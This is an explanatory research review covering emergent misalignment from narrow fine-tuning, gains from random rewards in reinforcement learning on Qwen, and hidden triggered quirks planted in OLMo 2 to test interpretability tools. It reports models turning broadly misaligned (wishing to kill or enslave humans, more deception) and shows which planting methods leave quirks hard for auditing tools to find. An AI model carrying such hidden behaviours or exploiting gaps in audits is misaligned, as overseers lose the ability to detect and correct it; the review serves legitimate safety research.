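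Newer open models did no better than earlier ones. In November 2025, Craig Dickson reported tests of nine Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, they gave misaligned answers in 0.68% of cases, up from 0.07% before. The rate was 0.96% when he asked for answers in JSON and 0.42% when he asked for ordinary text.

### Better training data for small models

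Turner, Soligo and colleagues solved much of this problem in June 2025 with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They replaced the insecure code with three sets of harmful advice in plain English: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to do extreme sports without proper precautions. Each set has at least 6,000 examples. An answer in the medical set might confidently tell someone with a worrying symptom that they don't need to see a doctor.

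They fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models from three families: Qwen2.5 (0.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion) and Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion). For the main experiments they used LoRA at rank 32 and kept Betley and colleagues' questions and thresholds.

| Starting checkpoint | Training data | Misaligned | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Insecure code | 6% | 67% |
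| Larger Qwen2.5 models, highest rate | Harmful advice | 40% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Harmful advice | 9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Harmful advice | 8% | 69% |

Gemma was generally less affected than Qwen or Llama. Full fine-tuning also produced the effect, so LoRA was not responsible for it.

They then reduced the rank to find the smallest change that would still work. A single rank-1 adapter in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was enough to make about a fifth of the answers misaligned. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds

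(a · x) b

to the layer's output for input x. The term a · x is one number, which determines how much of the fixed vector b the adapter adds. In the layer they used, a has 13,824 entries and b has 5,120, so they trained 18,944 numbers in a model with more than 14 billion. This made the change much easier to study, since everything the model had learned in fine-tuning acted through one vector.

### Finding the change inside the model

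Turner and colleagues saved the adapter throughout training, so they could track how the misalignment developed. The vector b rotated sharply over a short part of the run instead of turning steadily towards its final direction. Misaligned answers became common at about the same point, although the change in behaviour was clear only when they scaled up the adapter. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made these measurements on GPT-4o, because they require access to the model's weights.

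In a companion paper, Soligo and colleagues looked for the same change in the activations. Like the refusal direction, their "misalignment direction", v, is a difference between average activations, here between a fine-tuned Qwen model's misaligned and aligned answers. Scaled to length 1, it can be removed from any activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then h · v is 2, and subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Removing the direction while the model was running eliminated most of the misaligned answers. A direction taken from one model also worked on models trained on other kinds of harmful advice, so the researchers concluded that different training data leads to the same internal change.

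Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in GPT-4o, which they reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, including one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Outside researchers can't repeat this work because GPT-4o's weights aren't public, but they can test Soligo and colleagues' claim on open models.

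A group at the University of Chicago did so and found that the direction is less general than it had seemed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained Ai2's Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on different data sets and compared the resulting directions. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. Between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, so those two directions were unrelated. The difference also affected removal:

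| Olmo model trained on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4.5% |
| Its own direction removed | 1.3% |
| The direction from the insecure-code model removed | 15.3% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the rate. Soligo and colleagues had tested similar data sets, all consisting of people asking for advice.

The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment it produces. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small Python functions that return the same advice, and rewrote the insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for advice about it. With the same content, training on the code version produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the advice version. This probably explains partly why the original insecure code has a weak effect on open models.

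They also found that the effect is strongest on questions that the model, before fine-tuning, represents much like its training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model.

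Soligo and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2026 for why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and reaches a lower training loss. Gradient descent would then tend to find the general solution unless something in the training data penalised it.

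### Whether the effect needs safety training

The models in most of these experiments had already gone through safety training, so fine-tuning might simply have undone it. Giordani (2025) argues for this explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which compares the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its instruction-tuned version and the version trained on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code models assigned similar, fairly high probabilities to an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower one.

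This similarity is weak evidence. Pretraining data contains plenty of fiction about murderous machines, so a pretrained model can score such a sentence as plausible without tending to write one when asked for a wish. Giordani also reports that insecure code and its educational version produce gradients pointing in different or even opposite directions, but he centred the gradients before comparing them. If he subtracted an average over both data sets, that could have created much of the opposition. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite.

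A better test is to fine-tune a pretrained-only model, which has no safety training to lose. In the *Nature* version of their study, Betley and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and still found misaligned answers when they formatted the questions as code. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models using 240 unfinished sentences, which pretrained models can complete as easily as instruction-tuned ones. A judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than on secure code, in two runs with different random seeds. Model names indicate which checkpoints are pretrained-only.

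| Models | Pretrained-only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 (one run) | 0.22 and 0.18 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.34 and 1.00 | 0.29 and 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 and 2.06 | 0.33 and −0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 671B | 1.34 and 2.29 | 3.06 and 4.42 |

Three of the four pretrained-only models showed a statistically significant effect in one of their two runs. The pretrained-only model was affected more than the instruction-tuned one for Qwen3 30B and Llama 70B, but less for DeepSeek. Safety training is therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment, though it may change how strong the effect is.

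Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but had not trained to refuse. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The effect therefore doesn't require safety training, but it may still depend on other post-training, which this model had been through.

### Replications in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models on insecure code and found a significant effect in both runs for only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets, most of which were not about code. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

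shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. A shift of 1 means every answer shows the behaviour after training.

The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models by family. The two columns use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Family | Model | Insecure code, loss of alignment out of 10, two runs | 13 data sets, average shift |
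|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (closed) | 2.38 | – |
| | gpt-oss-120B | 0.11 and 0.35 | – |
| | gpt-oss-20B | −1.46 and −0.48 | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 and 4.42 | – |
| Qwen | Qwen3-235B | 1.02 and 1.21 | – |
| | Qwen3-32B | – | 0.197 |
| | Qwen3-30B | 0.29 and 0.24 | – |
| | Qwen3-8B | – | 0.236 |
| | Qwen3-4B | −0.28 and 0.28 | – |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | – | 0.001 |
| Llama | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.33 and −0.37 | 0.306 |
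| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 and 0.18 | – |
| Mistral | Ministral-3-14B | – | 0.565 |
| Gemma | Gemma-3-12B | – | 0.220 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | – | 0.217 |
| | Gemma-4-31B | – | 0.079 |

Results for Llama-3.3-70B, the only model in both studies, depend heavily on the choice of data and test. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect from insecure code, but Domingues and colleagues rank the model second of eight for average shift. Domingues and colleagues' own insecure-code results help explain the difference. After training on the original insecure-code data, their eight models had an average rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination on the broader test.

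Shifts differ between model families and between generations of the same family. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 had much smaller shifts than Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Most of the remaining shift in Gemma-4-31B is in deception, at 0.425, while the other seven behaviours average 0.024. The deception figure needs careful interpretation because models already deceived in 46% to 70% of answers before training. From a starting rate of 60%, a shift of 0.425 is a rise of 17 percentage points.

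The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the training method. Three quarters of the model's layers use a recurrent mechanism instead of attention, and the LoRA adapters were not applied to that mechanism. However, Li and colleagues got clear misalignment from Qwen3.5-27B, which has a similar design, so the architecture alone does not prevent the effect. Ministral's high score may partly reflect damage to the model rather than misalignment, because training lowered its ability scores by 6.7 points and made many more of its answers incoherent. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

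A model can also show no misalignment on standard questions but give misaligned answers to other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat data. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told it to put its answer in a code template. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, so it is not specific to OpenAI's models.

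Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. They saved checkpoints about every five steps and looked for the last one with no statistically significant loss of alignment. On average, models at that point had learned 93% of the insecure-code task. But a noisy test can miss a small difference, so some of these checkpoints may already have been slightly misaligned. Early stopping failed for models trained on bad medical advice, which became misaligned long before they had learned most of the task.

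### Small open models and frontier models

A serious objection to the small model organisms is that they may not reproduce what happened in GPT-4o. Insecure code has a strong effect on GPT-4o and almost none on a typical open model, so researchers switched to harmful advice, which is much closer to the test questions. Generalising from reckless medical advice to reckless financial advice is less surprising than generalising from bad code to calls for enslaving humanity. Li and colleagues found unrelated directions, which suggests that the mechanism may differ too. Researchers might therefore learn little about GPT-4o by removing the medical direction from a small Qwen model.

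Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to support the objection, since they found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the effect of insecure code. The correlation is based on 13 models, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. They also counted all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, both fewer than a 70-billion-parameter Llama uses. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model, which could also have affected the ranking. Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout and found no clear relationship with size.

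The best evidence that harmful advice is a reasonable way to study the effect comes from GPT-4o itself. Wang and colleagues found that bad advice misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did, as happens in open models, and that the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, whichever kind of data had caused the problem. This does not show that small models share GPT-4o's mechanism. Even a perfect match would not settle what happens in the best models of late 2026, which are well ahead of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

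DeepSeek-V3.1 offers a more direct test. It is open-weight, and insecure code affected it more than it affected GPT-4o in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. Researchers could look for a misalignment direction in this model and compare it with the one in Qwen2.5-14B. This would be expensive because the weights alone take up 671 GB at one byte per parameter, which is more than eight 80 GB GPUs can hold, and training needs additional memory.

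## Why training on random rewards helped Qwen and not other models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics, on maths problems and rewarded its answers by coin toss. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Many researchers were then testing new reinforcement learning methods mainly or only on Qwen, so some of their conclusions may hold only for Qwen.

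### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

The usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. Shao and colleagues used 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
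3. The algorithm works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for the others.

The quantity in the third part is the advantage. For answer i with reward rᵢ it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

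When a coin toss decides the reward, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero. If most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too, so the share of right answers among those rewarded doesn't explain why random rewards help.

### The gains under five kinds of reward

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each kind of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

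| Reward | Answers that score 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match that most common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

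Rewarding incorrect answers may work because many wrong answers are nearly right, so training still reinforces mostly sound reasoning. Random rewards eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points whether they were given with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. With a probability of zero, nothing changed because every advantage was zero.

The team repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most rewards, including the incorrect one. The two OLMo 2 models improved clearly only with correct rewards and changed little with spurious ones. Llama 3 models also gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Two published training methods that need few or no correct labels, test-time RL and one-shot RL, also produced strong gains on Qwen and often none on other models.

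Part of Qwen's gain comes from a low starting score. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before each question, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8%, only two percentage points below the model trained on random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

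### A habit of reasoning in code

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it made up the output. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had brought out a useful habit the model already had from pretraining.

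The change of habit explains about half of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, the new score would have been

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% = 59.5%

which is 10 points above the start, while the model actually gained 21.

A direct test supports the explanation. When the researchers made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points without training, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4. It already used code in 92.2% of its answers and did worse when it used code. Nearly all of its gain from training came from questions where it stopped using code.

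Training probably brings out several habits at once, not just writing code. In runs where answers containing Python could never earn a reward, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. Discouraging repetition also helped.

### How a coin toss could strengthen a habit

Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that keeps each update small. For each token, the algorithm compares the probability under the updated model with the probability under the model that wrote the answer:

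ρ = new probability ÷ old probability

Training then maximises the smaller of ρA and ρ′A, where ρ′ is ρ limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. When ρ is above 1.2, answers with a positive advantage no longer push the token's probability up, but those with a negative advantage still push it down. When ρ is below 0.8, answers with a negative advantage no longer push the probability down, but those with a positive advantage still push it up. Between these limits, the pushes from random rewards cancel out on average.

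Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token at 0.02 has a limit of 0.024, so after a small rise clipping pushes its probability back down. Over many updates, the model would do more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes writing code, which correlates with right answers. Llama and OLMo 2 7B wrote no code, so clipping could not reinforce that behavior in them.

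With clipping turned off, random rewards gave no gain on average over several runs, though single runs sometimes improved a lot by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result with the same model. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping declined. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. That ratio is weaker evidence against clipping than it seems, because random pushes partly cancel. Their sum grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a steady bias grows in proportion to it. A bias 17 times smaller than the random pushes could match their sum after about 17² = 289 updates, and a 300-step run in the original experiment had about 2,400. The conflicting runs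 are stronger evidence, although both teams saw large differences between runs.

Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model decides who benefits. If n of G answers are right, random rewards cost the right answers an average total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n) ÷ G

compared with correct rewards. For 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are right and 3 when 12 are right, so a stronger model suffers less. But the same formula gives the total advantage that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards leave the right answers with exactly zero on average, however strong the model is. It also gives 3 when only 4 answers are right. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but by itself it doesn't explain why they improve.

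With random rewards, a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had already trained on the outputs of its R1 model improved about as much as Qwen did. This shows that training after pretraining can make a Llama model respond to random rewards.

### Memorised test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed exactly.

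| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests appeared after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. On MATH-500, the Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one case the prompt broke off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Guessing cannot produce hundreds of right answers to incomplete problems, so Qwen's training data almost certainly contained many of them.

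To find out whether memory caused the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 for training and 300 for testing at each length. The answers often had long decimals, so they gave partial credit for close answers:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true answer. If b is 10 and a is 10.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725. Training with this reward steadily improved Qwen until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

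Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen recall stored answers. They accept that clipping makes likely tokens even more likely, and argue that on MATH-500 those tokens are memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that such training switches Qwen from reasoning to recalling from memory.

The new problems don't fully separate the two explanations, however. Long decimal arithmetic differs a lot from competition mathematics, and writing a program that never runs may help less with it, so a small gain could also fit the habit explanation. AIME 2025 is a fairer comparison because it resembles AIME 2024. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but Shao and colleagues found that such gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. This favours contamination, although each test has only 30 questions.

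Shao and colleagues, however, report that Qwen still answers correctly when the numbers in a familiar problem are changed, which it could not do by reciting a stored answer. They also report that it stops using code when the same problem is told with a different story. Qwen may have learned from many worked solutions to similar problems, which would make it hard to tell whether it is remembering those solutions or following a habit.

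### What later work has settled

Contamination cannot fully explain gains from random rewards in general. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains in OLMo 2 7B on newly generated problems. They used checkpoints that Ai2 had saved during the model's training. With checkpoints from early pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. With later ones, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. With checkpoints from mid-training, the final stage, in which Ai2 used selected, higher-quality text, some runs with random rewards also reached high scores.

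One experiment compared a checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on both sets with identical random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
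| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so answer quality cannot explain the difference. It must come from what the model learned during those 5 billion tokens.

The averages can hide large differences between runs. The 16 runs in the second row gained 72 points in total (16 × 4.5), and the best run accounted for 66.5 of them. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. An experiment with only one run would most likely have shown almost no gain, but it could have shown a very large one. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in OLMo 2, though they also used a different test.

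*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and calls the cause of Qwen's gains an open question, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It finds agreement that a benchmark released before the model can make any reward look useful. Nobody has measured how much of Qwen's 21.4-point gain came from memory, from a better habit or from chance.

### What this means for safety experiments

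If a safety researcher trains Qwen with a new reward for honesty and its honesty improves, the improvement may come from a tendency Qwen learned in pretraining. The same reward might do nothing for a model without that tendency. The experiments above tested only mathematics, so they don't show how random rewards affect honesty or refusals, though the algorithm is the same whatever the reward measures.

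The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and adding a run with spurious rewards as a control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points from correct rewards, only 7.7 more than from random ones. Without the control, researchers would credit the correctness of the reward with nearly four times its apparent contribution. The control also needs several runs, because Mao and colleagues' results varied widely.

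The families should also differ in their pretraining. Testing a method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B covers only one family's pretraining, because DeepSeek built its model from a Qwen model. A newer Qwen doesn't solve the problem either, since Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3.

A method that works on Qwen and fails on Llama may still be useful, but the claim should be about Qwen until someone finds out how the two models differ. The failure can also be informative. Comparing Qwen with OLMo led Shao and colleagues to notice the code.

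### Checking the training data

Searching Qwen's training data for MATH-500 could settle the argument about memory, but Alibaba has not published that data. Researchers can instead give the model part of a problem and see whether it completes the rest. If it does so word for word, it has almost certainly seen the problem. If it fails, it may still have seen a translation, a paraphrase or the solution alone. The test also can't show how often a problem appeared in the training data, or whether a worked solution in Python came with it.

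Researchers can search OLMo 2's training data for solutions written in code as well as for the test questions. They can also look at the text the model was being trained on when Mao and colleagues' checkpoints first responded to random rewards.

A fully open model such as OLMo would also allow a controlled experiment. Researchers could continue training two copies of a checkpoint from before mid-training, adding the MATH-500 problems and solutions to the data for only one of them. If random rewards then raised the MATH-500 score of that copy alone, over enough runs to rule out luck, contamination would be the cause. This would show what effect memorised answers can have in OLMo, but the share of Qwen's gain that came from memory would still be an estimate.

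## Hidden behaviours planted in OLMo 2 to test interpretability tools

A model with a dangerous tendency might behave well during tests, so safety researchers want tools that can find such tendencies in its activations. To test a tool, they make a model organism by training a known quirk into a model, then check whether someone who doesn't know the quirk can identify it with the tool's help. Several tools have done well. But in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted the same three quirks by seven methods and found that a tool's success depended heavily on the method. Their most realistic method reran part of OLMo 2's training, which required Ai2's published data.

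### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a quirk by fine-tuning a finished model on text about little else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 model organisms made in this way from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

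δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The texts had nothing to do with the quirk, but δ still revealed it. A small Gemma model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and when the researchers translated its δ into words, the top result was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52. When they added δ to the model's activations and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake instead.

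An AI agent that was given these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the component along δ, the models predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. Ordinary chat training covers many subjects and left little or no trace. A tool that can tell a model was trained on documents about cakes may therefore miss a habit that a model picked up in ordinary training.

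### Sixty-one models with three quirks

Szablewski and colleagues chose harmless quirks, each with a trigger and a reaction:

| Quirk | Trigger | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| CakeBake | A question about baking a cake | States one of eight false facts, such as an oven temperature of 450°F |
| ItalianFood | An open question about food | Favours Italian dishes |
| MilitarySubmarine | A military subject | Mentions submarines |

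The researchers used three kinds of data to train each quirk into a model. The first is transcripts of an assistant showing the quirk. The second is synthetic documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that convey it indirectly. The third, used for direct preference optimization (DPO), is pairs of answers in which only the preferred one shows the quirk. They used each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, which makes six methods. The seventh, integrated DPO, includes the quirk in a model's broader preference training.

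The team trained 61 organisms in total. The first 42 comprise one for each combination of three quirks, seven methods and two starting models, OLMo2-1B and Google's gemma-3-1b-it. The team then retrained the OLMo cake models on two further orderings of the data, which added 14, and five of the submarine models on newly generated data.

### Matching the strength of a quirk

Suppose one model mentions submarines in 90% of its answers about war and another in 30%. If a tool finds the quirk only in the first, the training method may have made the quirk easier to detect, or the quirk may just be stronger. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, so it is not reliable evidence about training methods.

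Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 trigger prompts, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the variants of each quirk had similar rates.

| Quirk | OLMo before training | OLMo variants compared |
|---|---|---|
| CakeBake | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| ItalianFood | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| MilitarySubmarine | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

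The Italian-food models are less closely matched than they look. The weakest variant rose 6.2 points above the starting rate and the strongest rose 11.5. Some of that gap is sampling noise, since each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but it is still a reason not to read much into small differences between these models.

A quirk could also be detected if it appeared in answers to unrelated prompts. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, the models in the main comparison showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1.0%. The team also had a language model guess each quirk from ordinary answers alone. Its guesses were fairly accurate for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left these models and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results.

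### Four tools for reading activations

All four tools can work on the difference between a model organism's activations and those of a reference model. For OLMo, the reference model was the checkpoint from before preference training.

| Tool | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English | How often an investigator who reads the descriptions names the quirk |
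| Activation steering | Adds the average difference to the activations while the model writes, which exaggerates what training changed | How close the investigator's guess is, from 1 to 5 |
| Logit lens | Applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer, to see which tokens they favour | Total probability of the tokens related to the quirk |
| Jacobian lens | Does the same after correcting for how later layers usually transform the activations | As for the logit lens |

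The output step in the logit lens multiplies the activations by a matrix with one row per token, then turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For example, if the activation difference is (0.6, 0.2) and the vocabulary has two tokens, "submarine" with the row (5, 0) and "cake" with the row (0, 5), the scores are 3 and 1. "Submarine" then gets a probability of e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88.

The investigator, also a language model, isn't told what the quirk is. The test of the two lenses is easier, because the judge is given the quirk and only has to mark which of the top 100 tokens relate to it.

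### How much the training method mattered

The logit lens gave these results for the OLMo models. Each figure is the average share of probability on tokens related to the quirk, at the best of three layers.

| Training | CakeBake | ItalianFood | MilitarySubmarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
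| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

Training on unmixed transcripts made the submarine quirk 20 times as visible to the tools as integrated DPO did, though both models mentioned submarines in at least 75% of their answers. For the cake quirk, training on documents left the clearest traces, and training on transcripts left almost none. Many of the smallest figures are no higher than noise, which the team estimated by scoring each model for quirks it didn't have.

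All the submarine figures above come from the last layer, where the Jacobian lens and the logit lens give exactly the same output. The Jacobian lens therefore does not independently confirm those figures.

Activation oracles led the investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time for integrated DPO. The integrated model also scored lowest or second lowest with steering for essentially every quirk and both starting models. Steering worked best at the middle layer for Italian food and at later layers for submarines, so an auditor who tried only one layer could miss a quirk that steering can find at another. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on 12 Gemma models, but only one result was above the noise, and only barely.

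The logit lens worked far better with a reference model. For the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts, the lens put 68.7% of the probability on relevant tokens when it used the differences between that model's activations and the reference model's, and about 0.001% when it used the submarine model's activations alone. Auditors of a commercial model often have no earlier version to compare it with, but Ai2 publishes OLMo's intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can compute these differences for OLMo.

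The choice of starting model also affected which training methods produced quirks that the tools could detect most easily. The methods ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma for the Italian food quirk under oracles and steering, but quite differently for the cake quirk. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but limited resources restricted this check to the cake quirk, which the tools detected poorly in most variants.

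### Rerunning OLMo's preference training

Integrated DPO is meant to approximate the model that would have resulted if the original training data had contained the quirk. The researchers started from the OLMo checkpoint that Ai2 had saved after supervised fine-tuning and repeated Ai2's DPO stage, which uses 378,301 pairs of answers, with less than 2.5% of the data changed or added. They rewrote the preferred answer in about 1.2% of the pairs for the Italian food quirk, and added about 7,000 pairs adapted from another collection for the submarine quirk.

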